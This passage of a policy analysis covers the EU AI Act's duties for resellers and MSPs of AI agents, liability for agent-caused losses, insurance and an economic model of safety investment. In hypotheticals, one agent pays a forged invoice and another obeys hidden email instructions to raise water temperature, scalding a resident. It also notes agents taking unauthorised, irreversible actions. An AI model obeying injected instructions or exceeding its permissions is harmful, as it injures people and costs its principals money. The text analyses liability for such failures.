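| Marketplace | Unsettled | Provider of its own agents |
| Customer | Deployer | Provider, if it changes what a system is for |

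Under the EU AI Act's definitions, a distributor makes an AI *system* available, and a model without an interface is not yet a system. The Commission says that an agent counts as a system because it usually has an interface, according to a passage that Gardhouse and colleagues quote. A cloud platform that serves Claude to the agent vendor is therefore probably not a distributor, while the MSP that installs the finished agent is.

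The deployer is harder to identify when an MSP runs an agent for a customer. The accounting firm decided to use the agent, but the MSP sets its permissions and can switch it off, so either could be using it "under its authority". If the system is high-risk, whichever of them is the deployer must keep its logs, report serious incidents and assign a competent person to oversee it.

### What a distributor must check, and when it must stop selling

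If the MSP also resells a hiring agent, which is high-risk, it has a distributor's duties under Article 24. Before supplying the agent, the MSP must verify that it has a CE marking, by which the provider declares that the agent meets EU requirements. The agent must also come with a copy of the formal declaration and instructions for use (RGPD, *Article 24*). The MSP must also check that the provider has given its name and address and has a quality management system, and that any importer has given its contact details. The MSP could complete all these checks without running the agent.

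If the MSP considers, or has reason to consider, that the agent doesn't meet the requirements for high-risk systems, it must not supply the agent until those requirements are met. If the agent also presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the MSP must tell the provider or importer.

After a sale, an MSP with the same concern must correct the fault, withdraw or recall the agent, or make sure the provider or another responsible firm does so. If the agent poses the kind of risk just described, the MSP must immediately inform the provider or importer and the national authorities, with details of the fault and any corrective action. The last paragraphs of *Article 24* also allow an authority to demand the distributor's records and its cooperation in reducing a risk.

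The duty to hold back depends on "the information in its possession", so a distributor doesn't have to look for faults, but it can't ignore information it receives. If eight of the MSP's 120 customers complained that the hiring agent rejected nearly every applicant over 55, the MSP would have reason to doubt the agent, even if it didn't believe the complaints. A wholesale distributor could have reason to act sooner because it hears from many MSPs.

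Article 26 also requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident with a high-risk system to immediately inform first the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. This would give the hiring agent's vendor some of the information that the invoice agent's vendor has to negotiate for.

Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Lewis Silkin's *EU AI Act guidance on classifying high-risk AI systems* (2026). For small firms, the maximum is the lower of the two. An MSP with a turnover of €2 million could therefore be fined at most €60,000 for breaching Article 24.

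### How an intermediary becomes the provider

A provider has much heavier duties than a distributor. It must manage risks throughout the system's life, write technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, assess the system against the requirements, register it and correct its faults. A distributor, importer, deployer or other third party takes on these duties in three circumstances set out in Article 25. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* has the current text, as amended in July 2026.

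One way a reseller can take on a provider's duties under the Act is by putting its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. The firms involved can agree in a contract to divide those duties differently.

The second is making a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system that leaves it high-risk. A modification is substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in its original assessment and it either affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements or changes the purpose the provider assessed. If the vendor's documentation for the hiring agent covers a choice between two models, an MSP that switches between them probably hasn't made a substantial modification, but one that installs a third model may have.

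The third circumstance is changing the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. Article 25 mentions contracts only for the first circumstance, so a firm that modifies or repurposes a system can't rely on that wording to leave the duties with the vendor.

When any of these happens, the original provider stops being the provider of that system, but it must cooperate closely with the new one. The Omnibus made this duty more specific. According to the AI Act Service Desk, the original provider must, where relevant, supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. It can still protect its trade secrets.

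The original provider owes none of this help if it has "clearly specified" that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one. For general-purpose agents, this exemption could remove most of the duty. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat a system presented by its provider as broadly applicable as high-risk, unless the provider consistently limits its use or excludes high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising shows the agent ranking job applicants.

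If the vendor of a general office agent excludes high-risk uses everywhere, it has probably also met the condition for refusing to help. If it doesn't, its agent is likely to be high-risk already, which would make the vendor the provider from the start. The duty to help would therefore matter mainly for agents with a narrow stated purpose, such as scheduling meetings, whose vendors never mention high-risk uses. This reading combines the amended article with draft guidelines, so the final guidelines could change it.

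Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any company that supplies a model, tool, service or component for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. Companies that publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless what they publish is a general-purpose model. On a literal reading, a vendor that downloads an open-weight model for a hiring agent would therefore need an agreement with the model's developer, which may not know the vendor exists. The Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these agreements, which would help small vendors most.

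### Four cases

The table applies these rules to four firms. The invoice agent is not high-risk, and the hiring agent is.

| What the firm does | Invoice agent | Hiring agent |
|---|---|---|
| An MSP resells it unchanged | Distributor, but Article 24 doesn't apply | Distributor with all the duties in Article 24 |
| An MSP sells it under its own brand | Provider only if the MSP had it developed | Provider, subject to any contract that divides the duties |
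| An integrator turns a general office agent to screening applicants | The agent is no longer an ordinary office agent | Provider, if the original agent wasn't high-risk |
| A marketplace only lists it | No duties under Article 24 | Distributor if listing it counts as making it available |

The first outcome is the clearest, as long as the product really is unchanged. An MSP that sets permissions according to the vendor's manual is using the product as the vendor intended. If the MSP connects the hiring agent to other software, it is less clear whether the MSP has changed the system or just placed it beside another one. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026) criticizes the Commission for still not explaining where one AI system ends and the next begins.

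In principle, a managed service provider (MSP) with eight staff that puts its logo on the hiring agent becomes responsible for technical documentation about a product it didn't build. A contract could leave that work with the vendor, but the Act doesn't specify whether a regulator could still pursue the MSP if the vendor failed to do it.

Article 25 doesn't apply to the branded invoice agent, but the Act's basic definition of a provider includes a firm that has a system developed and sells it under its own name. An MSP that had Pax8 design an agent for it to sell as its own would probably be the provider from the start, while one that only relabeled a finished product might not be.

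The integrator becomes the provider if the general agent wasn't already high-risk. Having a recruiter click "approve" is unlikely to change that. Mayer Brown reports that under the draft guidelines, a tool that filters and ranks candidates is high-risk if its scores are the main input to the decision, while one that looks for discriminatory wording in a job advert is not. Slaughter and May says the draft treats split designs as a whole, so the integrator can't avoid this by having one agent read the CVs, another score them and a third rank them.

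The case is harder when there is no integrator. Suppose an office manager asks a general agent to rank 200 CVs, although the vendor has excluded that use. That single prompt may have changed the agent's purpose and made the customer its provider. The wording of Article 25 does not clearly rule out requiring technical documentation from a 40-person firm in this situation, though that seems harsh.

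The status of cloud marketplaces under the Act depends most on guidance. "Making available" means supplying a system for distribution or use in the course of business. An operator that takes the order, bills the customer and provides access looks like a supplier, while a catalogue that only links to the vendor's website does not. Most cloud marketplaces fall in between because they handle the order and the money while the vendor runs the agent. EU product safety law has separate duties for online marketplaces, which suggests that running one doesn't automatically make a company a distributor, but the AI Act has no such category.

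### What the Commission has issued

*Article 96* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the Commission to write guidelines on Article 25 and on substantial modification. In its draft guidelines on high-risk classification, published on May 19, 2026, the Commission repeats the three circumstances in which a party becomes a new provider and says in a footnote that separate guidelines will explain them. The draft's general principles don't mention marketplaces.

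In June, CERRE reported that the AI Office was still developing the guidelines on the value chain and substantial modification. They don't seem to have been published since, even in draft. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) described a separate document, a draft template that certain deployers will use to assess effects on fundamental rights. Consultation on the draft guidelines on high-risk classification closed on July 23. The only published target for a final version seems to be the end of 2026, given in *Draft high-risk guidelines* by a small newsletter, EU AI Regulation Decoded.

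Guidelines wouldn't settle every dispute, because they are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But an MSP that has to decide in 2027 whether to put its brand on a hiring agent probably won't want to wait for a court case.

### When somebody retrains the model

General-purpose models have their own rules, which have applied since August 2025. Among other things, a model's provider must keep documentation up to date for "downstream providers", the companies that build the model into their own systems (European Commission, 2025). That includes the agent vendor but not an MSP that only resells the finished agent, so this duty doesn't require anyone to pass the documentation further down the chain.

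Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act doesn't settle who is responsible after somebody modifies a model. The Commission has tried to fill this gap with guidelines, under which a firm becomes the provider of a modified model if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission presumes such a change if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the firm doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other, according to Freshfields.

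An MSP is very unlikely to cross this line. Suppose it trains a model with 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, on 20,000 invoices of 500 tokens each. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the parameters times the tokens, which gives 4.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The lower fallback threshold is about 70,000 times as high. The Commission expects few current modifications to qualify, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

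Even a firm that did qualify would be responsible only for its own changes, for example by adding its new data sources to the original documentation, as CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains. This limit is sensible, since the firm can't document training it didn't do.

The computing power used in further training is a poor guide to safety, because a small amount of training can weaken a model's refusals. The threshold is only a presumption, and the Commission says each case needs its own assessment, so a firm that deliberately removed a very capable model's safeguards might become its provider even below the threshold. A firm that removed them by accident may never consider whether it has become the provider.

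The model rule also applies separately from Article 25. An integrator that lightly trains a model to read CVs wouldn't become the model's provider, but it could become the provider of a high-risk hiring system. It could take on a system provider's full duties even if it used no training compute and changed the agent's purpose only by writing new instructions.

### Ordinary office agents

The Act's reach over intermediaries is limited mainly because Articles 24 and 25 concern high-risk systems. Even if the invoice agent paid a forged bill at all 120 of the MSP's customers, Article 24 would not require the MSP or the wholesale distributor to stop selling it. Other laws might still apply, including those on product liability and network security, but the AI Act imposes few obligations on anyone who merely resells such an agent.

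Some duties remain. Since August 2, 2026, the provider of an agent that deals directly with people has had to design it so that they know it is an AI, unless that is obvious. According to Mayer Brown, the Commission's final guidelines add that the agent must disclose whom it is acting for. If the invoice agent emails a supplier about a missing order number, it should identify itself as an AI working for the accounting firm. The design duty falls on the agent vendor, so an MSP that rewrote the agent's instructions and lost the disclosure would not clearly be breaking any duty of its own.

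One argument for leaving ordinary agents out is the cost to MSPs, many of which have fewer than ten staff. The European Commission says that most AI systems pose limited or no risk. If each MSP had to collect declarations and certificates for every office product, it might offer fewer products or charge small customers more, without testing anything. Another argument is that the people who could be harmed have different amounts of control. The accounting firm chose its invoice agent and can bargain for a payment limit, whereas a rejected job applicant had no say in the employer's software and may never learn the reason for the rejection.

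The draft guidelines could also narrow the gap. If the final version keeps the rule on broadly applicable systems, a vendor that says its agent can do any office job will have a high-risk product unless it clearly excludes high-risk uses. Many vendors will probably add these exclusions, and MSPs could then at least tell customers clearly what an agent is not for.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue against the limit. They say the Act assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable and that firms have distinct roles. Agents fit all three assumptions poorly. Because classification depends partly on intended use, and agents can adapt to many uses, systems with a large effect on the world may fall outside the Act's core duties. They add that somebody has to keep managing an agent's risks after installation, since the developer can't foresee them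 all.

The invoice agent supports their argument. It is dangerous mainly because the MSP gives it access to a bank account and to a mailbox that strangers can write to. Granting that access doesn't change the agent's name or purpose, and the vendor planned for it, so none of the circumstances in Article 25 apply. The Act can therefore impose fewer duties for an agent that can empty a company's account than for one that ranks ten applicants for a shop job.

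Moving every agent into the high-risk class would be a poor remedy, though. Gardhouse and colleagues find that even the high-risk requirements fit agents badly, because "accuracy" depends on a clear standard for a correct answer, and many agent tasks have none. Detecting forged invoices is easier to assess than most tasks, since an invoice is either genuine or not, but the same agent may also draft emails and decide which bill to query first.

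A narrower change would apply only two of the distributor's duties, stopping supply and reporting risks, to all agents that can move money or delete data. These duties depend on information a distributor already has, so they would require very little of an MSP until something went wrong. Lawmakers would have to broaden the definition of risk to include financial loss, because the present wording covers health, safety and fundamental rights.

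## Who pays when a resold agent causes harm

Suppose the accounting firm is in Ireland, and its agent reads a forged invoice and pays €80,000 into a criminal's account. Regulators can fine companies under the EU AI Act, but the Act gives the firm no right to compensation. To get its money back, the firm has to rely on older law: contract, negligence, product liability, or the law of agency, which determines when one party is legally responsible for what another does.

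The forger owes the whole sum but will be hard to find, so the firm will probably ask its bank for a refund first. EU banks must normally refund payments that a customer didn't authorise. However, the agent paid with permissions granted on the firm's behalf, so the bank will probably say the firm authorised the payment. In the US, JPMorgan Chase is blocking outside AI agents from logging in to customers' accounts (Hong, *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*, 2026) and has warned that customers who give an agent their login details will bear the losses (ActuIA, *Agents IA*, 2026).

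Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have also had to compare the payee's name with the account number before a transfer. That check could expose a forger who used a real supplier's name. But if the bank warns of a mismatch and the agent confirms the payment anyway, the firm will struggle to hold the bank liable.

### Contract: as far as the MSP

The firm's only contract in the chain is with its MSP. Irish law implies a promise in service contracts that the supplier will use due skill, care and diligence, although two businesses can agree to exclude it. If the firm's contract doesn't exclude it, the firm can argue that no competent MSP would connect an agent that reads strangers' emails to a bank account without a payment limit. The MSP will reply that it was hired for IT support and that the firm is responsible for deciding how much to pay suppliers. Either side could win if the contract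 doesn't mention agents.

Even if the firm wins, it may not recover much. If it pays the MSP €2,000 a month and the contract caps liability at 12 months' fees, the firm recovers at most €24,000 and loses the other €56,000. The MSP can try to recover its €24,000 from the distributor, but it probably bought the agent "as is". The firm and the MSP, the two smallest companies in the chain, would then bear the whole loss.

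### Negligence: suing a company further up

The firm can sue the agent vendor or the developer for negligence without a contract, but it must show that the company owed it a duty of care. Courts in Ireland, England and most US states are reluctant to find such a duty for pure economic loss, meaning money lost without any injury or damage to property. Their main worry is that one careless act could make a company liable to an unlimited number of strangers. French law has no general bar of this kind, so the same firm might do better in France.

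The main exception in Irish and English law applies when a company takes responsibility for the accuracy of a statement it makes to someone, and that person reasonably relies on the statement. If the vendor had assured the firm in writing that the agent never pays a new supplier without approval, the firm would have a much better case. A general advertisement would probably not be enough.

The vendor could also argue that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) answers this well by pointing out that the legal test is whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, and that the exact way it happened matters much less. Agents have already taken unauthorised and irreversible actions in public, so their unpredictability is itself a foreseeable risk. This argument helps to prove carelessness, but it doesn't remove the bar on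 recovering pure economic loss.

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to prove fault and causation in such cases, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses renewed calls for a replacement with the MEP Brando Benifei and others. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Parliament's centrist groups disagreed about the idea in October 2026.

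### Agency: whose act was it?

Software is not a legal person and can't owe duties, so an AI agent isn't an agent in the legal sense. Courts tend to treat what it does as the act of the company using it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 case that Blycha and colleagues cite, a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The accounting firm would probably fail too if it argued to its bank that the software had made the payment.

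The MSP, by contrast, can be the firm's legal agent. When it accepts permissions on the firm's behalf, it may bind the firm to the consequences. The firm can then complain that the MSP was careless or exceeded its authority, but that claim depends on their contract. Agency law therefore tends to leave the €80,000 loss with the firm.

A statute can change this by making the agent liable too. The leading AI case, *Mobley v. Workday*, is about such a statute. Derek Mobley alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's screening software and got none. He sued Workday, not the employers, for discrimination. According to the law firm Proskauer, the court dismissed the first version of his case in January 2024 because he hadn't shown that Workday was an "employment agency".

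Mobley tried again, arguing that Workday was the employers' agent. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) let that claim proceed. US discrimination statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of one. Epstein Becker Green, another law firm, explains that the court relied on an older ruling that an agent can itself be liable when an employer hands it functions that employers traditionally perform, which include rejecting applicants.

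The court contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet, who has no part in the decision when an employer uses it to sort applicants by date of birth and remove everyone over 40. *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) describes how the court has kept to this distinction. In May 2025 the court let applicants aged 40 and over join a nationwide collective age claim, but only if an employer had switched on Workday's own AI features and the applicants had gone through them. Being screened on criteria the employer chose does not qualify an applicant to join.

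In June 2026 the judge also let a disability claim and claims under California law go ahead, but dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday denies discriminating and says its tools don't make hiring decisions. The court has not decided whether the tools discriminate. It will hear arguments about a full class action on March 9, 2027.

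On this reasoning, an MSP that only installs a hiring agent looks more like the spreadsheet's maker, while one that chooses the screening criteria and rejects applicants for its customers looks more like Workday. The ruling depends on the wording of discrimination statutes, so it wouldn't help the accounting firm, because no similar statute covers paying a forged invoice.

### Product liability, and a variant in which somebody is hurt

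Product liability is the most promising route to companies further up the chain because the victim needs neither a contract nor proof of carelessness. The EU is about to extend it to software through *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (European Parliament and Council, 2024), which includes software in its definition of a product and covers products placed on the market after December 8, 2026. A recital in the text the two institutions finalised, *Directive on liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council, 2024), treats software as a product whether it runs on the customer's computer or in the cloud.

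The accounting firm still can't use the directive, for two reasons. Only natural persons can claim, and the firm is a company. The directive also covers only death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for work. These limits on the type of loss would also rule out claims by a self-employed accountant who lost €80,000 in the same way and by PocketOS, whose deleted database was business data.

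Suppose the MSP also has a care home as a client. The home's agent answers maintenance emails and can adjust the hot water. Someone sends it an email with hidden instructions, the agent raises the temperature, and the water scalds a resident. The resident is a natural person with a physical injury, so she can claim her medical costs and lost income, plus compensation for pain where national law allows it.

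She has to prove that the agent was defective, meaning it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. The vendor is unlikely to succeed in arguing that scientific knowledge at the time couldn't have revealed the defect, because hostile text in emails is a well-known attack. A warning in the manual isn't enough to make a defective product safe. The vendor also can't reduce what it owes her by blaming the person who sent the email or a careless MSP, because the directive doesn't allow a reduction for what third parties did.

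The resident also gets help proving her claim. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the vendor to disclose what it knows, and must presume that the agent was defective if the vendor doesn't comply. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect, a causal link or both, she only has to show that they are likely, and the court must then presume them. She doesn't have to explain how the model works. The vendor can try to rebut either presumption.

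The table shows when each firm would have to compensate her.

| Firm | When it is liable |
|---|---|
| Agent vendor | If the agent was defective |
| Developer | If its model was a defective component that made the agent defective |
| Importer or the vendor's EU representative | If the vendor is outside the EU and its agent was defective |
| MSP that put its own brand on the agent | As the manufacturer |
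| MSP that substantially modified the agent | As the manufacturer, unless the defect was in a part it didn't affect |
| Any other MSP, reseller or wholesale distributor | If no liable firm in the EU can be identified and it fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of her request |
| Online platform | On the same terms as a distributor, if consumers can buy there and it appears to be the seller |

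An ordinary MSP mainly needs to meet the one-month deadline. If the resident asks who made the agent, the MSP only has to name its wholesale distributor within that month. The distributor then has to answer the same question. The right to claim can last ten years, so an MSP needs to keep records of who supplied each agent long after it stops selling it.

An MSP could take on much more liability without noticing. If it buys directly from an American vendor and is the first to supply the agent in the EU, it may be the importer, and so liable even when it isn't at fault. The directive is unclear about how this applies to software that customers use over the internet, so small MSPs have a reason to prefer vendors with an EU subsidiary that sells the product itself.

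Connecting the agent to the boiler could also count as a substantial modification. Unless product safety law sets another test, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment didn't foresee, and also changes or increases the danger. Putting an agent built to answer emails in charge of hot water would probably meet both conditions. The vendor could also argue that it never consented to the connection, since merely making a connection technically possible doesn't count as consent.

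The developer has its own defence, because a component maker isn't liable if the defect is attributable to the design of the finished product. The developer will say that the vendor should never have let the model control hot water without a temperature limit. If the vendor used an open-weight model that somebody published outside any commercial activity, the resident can't claim against the model's maker under the directive, but she can still claim against the vendor.

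When several companies are liable, the resident can claim the full amount from any of them, and no contract can limit what they owe her. Contracts may still limit what the companies recover from each other, because the directive bans such limits only "in relation to the injured person". Suppose she recovers €300,000 from an MSP that had put its brand on the agent. The MSP can try to recover that money from the vendor under national law, but a contractual liability cap could reduce how much it gets.

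### Which countries are ready?

All 27 EU countries have to write the directive into national law by December 9, 2026, and many will be late. By late summer 2026, three countries (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) had finished, 12 had a draft, seven had taken only initial steps and five had made no visible progress, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the governing coalition's announcement, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Five days before the deadline, Austria's government still had not submitted a bill to parliament, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). *Transposition Time*, by the law firm CMS, notes that Northern Ireland also has to apply the directive.

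Ireland was among the seven in the early stages. A directive doesn't by itself create duties between private parties, so if Ireland is late, the scalded resident would have to rely on Ireland's 1991 statute. Judges would have to interpret it in line with the directive as far as the statute's wording allows. If that failed, she might be able to claim compensation from the Irish state for its delay.

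Countries generally can't make their rules stricter or looser than the directive, but some seem to be trying. Denmark proposes to keep its own rule that distributors must prove they didn't make the product dangerous. Naming the manufacturer within a month would therefore not be enough to protect a Danish MSP. Reed Smith expects the courts may have to decide whether Denmark can keep the rule.

Agents already on the market before December 9 normally stay under the old rules, but they may soon come under the new ones. Under the directive's recitals, a product that is substantially modified by an update or an AI system's continued learning counts as newly placed on the market when the modification happens.

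### American sellers and Amazon's marketplace

US law is by default much tougher on sellers. Since the 1960s, most states have made every business in the chain of sale strictly liable for injuries from a defective product, including a shop that never opened the box. This lets the injured person sue a nearby shop instead of a distant factory, and the shop can put pressure on its suppliers.

Many states have since passed statutes to protect innocent sellers. In Texas, for example, a seller that didn't make the product is generally not liable. Exceptions include sellers that helped design the product, altered it in a way that caused the harm, or actually knew about the defect. A seller can also be liable when the manufacturer is insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction. A reseller that only sends invoices would usually avoid liability in Texas, but an MSP that rewrote the agent's instructions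 might not.

Courts have disagreed about whether an online marketplace is a seller. In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a laptop battery from an outside vendor exploded and burned the buyer. A California appeal court held that Amazon could be strictly liable because it had stored the battery, taken the payment and shipped the package. In *Amazon v. McMillan*, a year later, a toddler had swallowed a battery from a remote control. Amazon had stored and shipped the remote, but the Texas Supreme Court ruled that it wasn't a seller under Texas law because it had never held title to it. Ohio's Supreme Court had also ruled for Amazon in 2020.

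Under the Californian approach, a cloud company's marketplace would probably be more exposed to liability for an AI agent if it runs the agent on its own servers and bills for it than if it only sends buyers to the vendor's website. Under the Texan approach, hosting might not matter, because software vendors usually license their products rather than transfer ownership.

All of this assumes that software is a product. Traditionally, US product liability covers tangible goods, and courts extend it to other things if they are sold and used in a similar way. The most important AI ruling so far is in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A Florida mother brought the case after her 14-year-old son died by suicide following long conversations with a chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed. The judge treated the Character.AI app as a product where the claims concerned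 its design, but not where they concerned the ideas it expressed.

The same judge let the mother sue Google. She alleged that Google's technology was a component of the app and that Google had taken a substantial part in integrating it. Under the usual US rule, the maker of a sound component isn't liable for a defective finished product unless it helped to integrate the component and the integration caused the defect. A developer that only rents out its model would have a good defence under that rule, but sending engineers to help build a customer's agent would weaken it.

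The case can't resolve these questions. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google told the court that they had agreed to settle, so there was no trial or appeal ruling. The order shows that such a claim can survive an early motion to dismiss, but other judges are free to disagree with it.

None of these US rulings would help recover the €80,000 either, because most American courts reject product liability claims by businesses that have lost only money and leave them to whatever claims they have under their contracts.

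### Do safe harbours protect a marketplace?

Internet companies have special protection from liability for content they store for other people. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host isn't liable for illegal content that its users upload if it doesn't know about the content and removes it promptly once it does. In the US, Section 230 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided.

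A marketplace could probably rely on these rules if the vendor's listing falsely said that its agent "always asks before paying". The rules fit the agent's actions much less well, because the claim would be about a product that pays forgers rather than about published text. A federal appeals court drew this distinction in *Erie Insurance v. Amazon* (2019), a case about a headlamp that had set fire to a house. It held that Section 230 doesn't protect a seller from a claim that the product was defective, although Amazon won because the court didn't consider it the seller. If the marketplace also runs the model that composed the payment instruction, it is even harder to argue that somebody else provided all the information.

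In the EU, a marketplace that acts as a manufacturer, importer or distributor has the same liability as any other company in that role. A marketplace that is only an intermediary keeps the hosting protection, unless it leads an average consumer to believe it is the seller. That exception applies to platforms where consumers can buy, so it would probably not cover a catalogue that sells agents only to businesses, even if the injured person was a consumer. The scalded resident would then have to show that the marketplace had supplied the agent and was therefore a distributor.

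### What insurance covers

The accounting firm's best chance may be its own insurance. Many crime and cyber policies cover payments that a fraudster obtains by deception, but coverage depends heavily on the wording. Two American companies paid criminals who had impersonated their suppliers, and both companies claimed under their computer fraud cover. Apache, an oil company, lost in 2016 because the appeals court thought the fraudulent email was only incidental to the payment. American Tooling Center, which had lost about $834,000, won in a different appeals court in 2018.

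Some insurance policies apply when an employee has relied in good faith on a false instruction. If an agent paid a fraudulent invoice with no person involved, the insurer can argue that nobody was deceived. Before buying the agent, the firm could ask the insurer to confirm in writing that the policy covers payments made by software.

The relevant policy for a claim against the MSP is professional liability insurance, which covers clients' financial losses from bad work. General liability insurance covers injuries and property damage, so it would matter to the care home resident. Insurers have begun to exclude AI from both types of policy. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for several kinds of professional and management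 cover. Exclusions like these are optional, so two MSPs doing the same work may have very different cover.

European insurance policies may have gaps too. Reed Smith advises companies to compare their product, cyber and technology policies with the new directive. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), a trade press release, warns German businesses of gaps in their cover once the new law applies. But it is aimed at insurance brokers, who earn money when customers review their policies.

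Cyber insurers typically ask an MSP about its security, for example whether its administrators need a second login step, how it protects its remote access tools and whether it tests its backups. A wrong answer can lead to the loss of coverage. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued an electronics company that had declared it used a second login step when, according to Travelers, it mostly didn't. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. To price the risk of a forged invoice, an insurer would also have to ask what payments the MSP's agents can make and who approves them.

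### Should liability follow prevention or money?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) for placing losses on the "cheapest cost avoider", whoever can prevent an accident at the lowest cost. For the forged invoice, that could well be the MSP. Suppose it could hold every payment to a new supplier until a person approves it, at a cost of €100 per customer, or €12,000 for all 120. Suppose also that without this rule there is a 1% chance each year that the same attack takes €80,000 from every customer, or €9.6 million in total. The expected loss is then €96,000 a year, so the rule is clearly worth €12,000.

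The MSP may still not pay for the rule. If its assets are worth €500,000, it can't lose more than that, whatever a court orders. Its expected loss is then 1% of €500,000, or €5,000, which is less than the rule costs. In a 1986 article, the economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem, in which people who can't pay for the harm they cause have too little reason to prevent it. In this example, the MSP would need at least €1.2 million in assets for liability alone to make the rule worth buying.

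The same reasoning makes a small MSP reluctant to buy insurance, even though insurance should help. Cover of €5 million against this risk would cost at least €50,000 a year and protect the owners from an expected loss of only €5,000. Most of the benefit would go to the customers. If a customer or a law requires the cover, an insurer that checks for the approval rule could take most of the €50,000 off the premium, and the MSP would gladly spend €12,000 to get that discount. Without that check, careful and careless MSPs would pay the same premium.

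The alternative is to make a richer company pay, such as the cloud platform or the developer. Customers would be more likely to get their money, but a cloud platform can't tell a forged invoice from a real one, so it would mainly respond by charging everyone slightly more. Blycha and colleagues also warn that holding companies strictly liable for the agents they deploy could deter them from using agents at all if they have no practical way to manage or insure the risk. This concern is reasonable, although Blycha and colleagues have an interest in the problem looking serious because they propose a legal and technical system for managing it.

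The agent vendor is a better candidate for liability than the cloud platform. It usually has more money than a small MSP, and it could ship the approval rule as a default for every customer at once. It might therefore also be the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. But the vendor can't stop an MSP from switching the rule off, and an MSP would have little reason to be careful if the vendor paid for all the harm.

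When somebody is hurt, the EU directive does not choose between the two theories. The victim can recover from any liable company that has the money, and the companies then argue among themselves over who bears the cost. Extending this approach to business losses would help the accounting firm, but those losses are much harder to predict. One agent could pay out €80,000 at each of thousands of firms in a day, and a vendor facing unlimited claims might stop selling through small MSPs. A limit of, say, €100,000 per customer would cover the whole loss in this example and give insurers a figure they could price.

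Until the law changes, the accounting firm has to get the same result by contract. It can ask the MSP for a liability cap above €80,000 and for proof of insurance that covers payments an agent makes. It needs both, because the MSP can't pay a larger claim without the insurance, and the insurer won't pay more than the MSP legally owes.

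## What each party gains from investing in safety

A firm may make an agent safer because it fears lawsuits or because customers may pay more for a safer product, but a firm in a supply chain rarely keeps all of that extra revenue. If an agent vendor pays €10,000 for better testing and the developer takes half of the extra revenue, the vendor bears the whole cost for half the benefit. Two recent models of AI supply chains start from this problem but predict different effects when a law sets a minimum level of safety for the downstream firm, the one that builds on the developer's AI model.

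### How a developer and a vendor split the work

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modelled a developer and a downstream firm, which could be the vendor of the invoice agent. The developer brings the product to safety level b0 at a cost of c0 × b0². The vendor raises it to b1 at a cost of c1 × (b1 − b0)². Because the costs are squared, each improvement is dearer than the last. The product earns r for every unit of final safety. The developer gets a share s of that revenue and the vendor gets the rest, so their profits are:

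developer = s × r × b1 − c0 × b0²

vendor = (1 − s) × r × b1 − c1 × (b1 − b0)²

The vendor moves second, so its choice comes first in the calculation. One more unit of safety earns it (1 − s) × r and costs it 2 × c1 × (b1 − b0). It stops where the two are equal:

b1 − b0 = (1 − s) × r / (2 × c1)

The vendor therefore adds the same amount whatever it receives, and each unit the developer adds raises final safety by one unit. The developer stops where its own extra revenue equals its own extra cost:

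b0 = s × r / (2 × c0)

Suppose r is 1, both cost factors are 0.5 and the firms share revenue equally. Each adds 0.5, the product reaches 1.0, and each firm earns 0.375.

### A minimum standard that lowers safety

Now suppose a law forbids the vendor to sell anything with safety below 0.9. The law lowers the product's final safety from 1.0 to 0.9, because the developer now knows that the vendor must reach 0.9 even if the developer does nothing. In that case, the vendor can do all the work for 0.405 and still make a profit of 0.045, so it stays in business. The developer spends nothing and collects half of 0.9, so it earns 0.45 instead of 0.375.

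| Rule | Developer adds | Vendor adds | Final safety | Developer earns | Vendor earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
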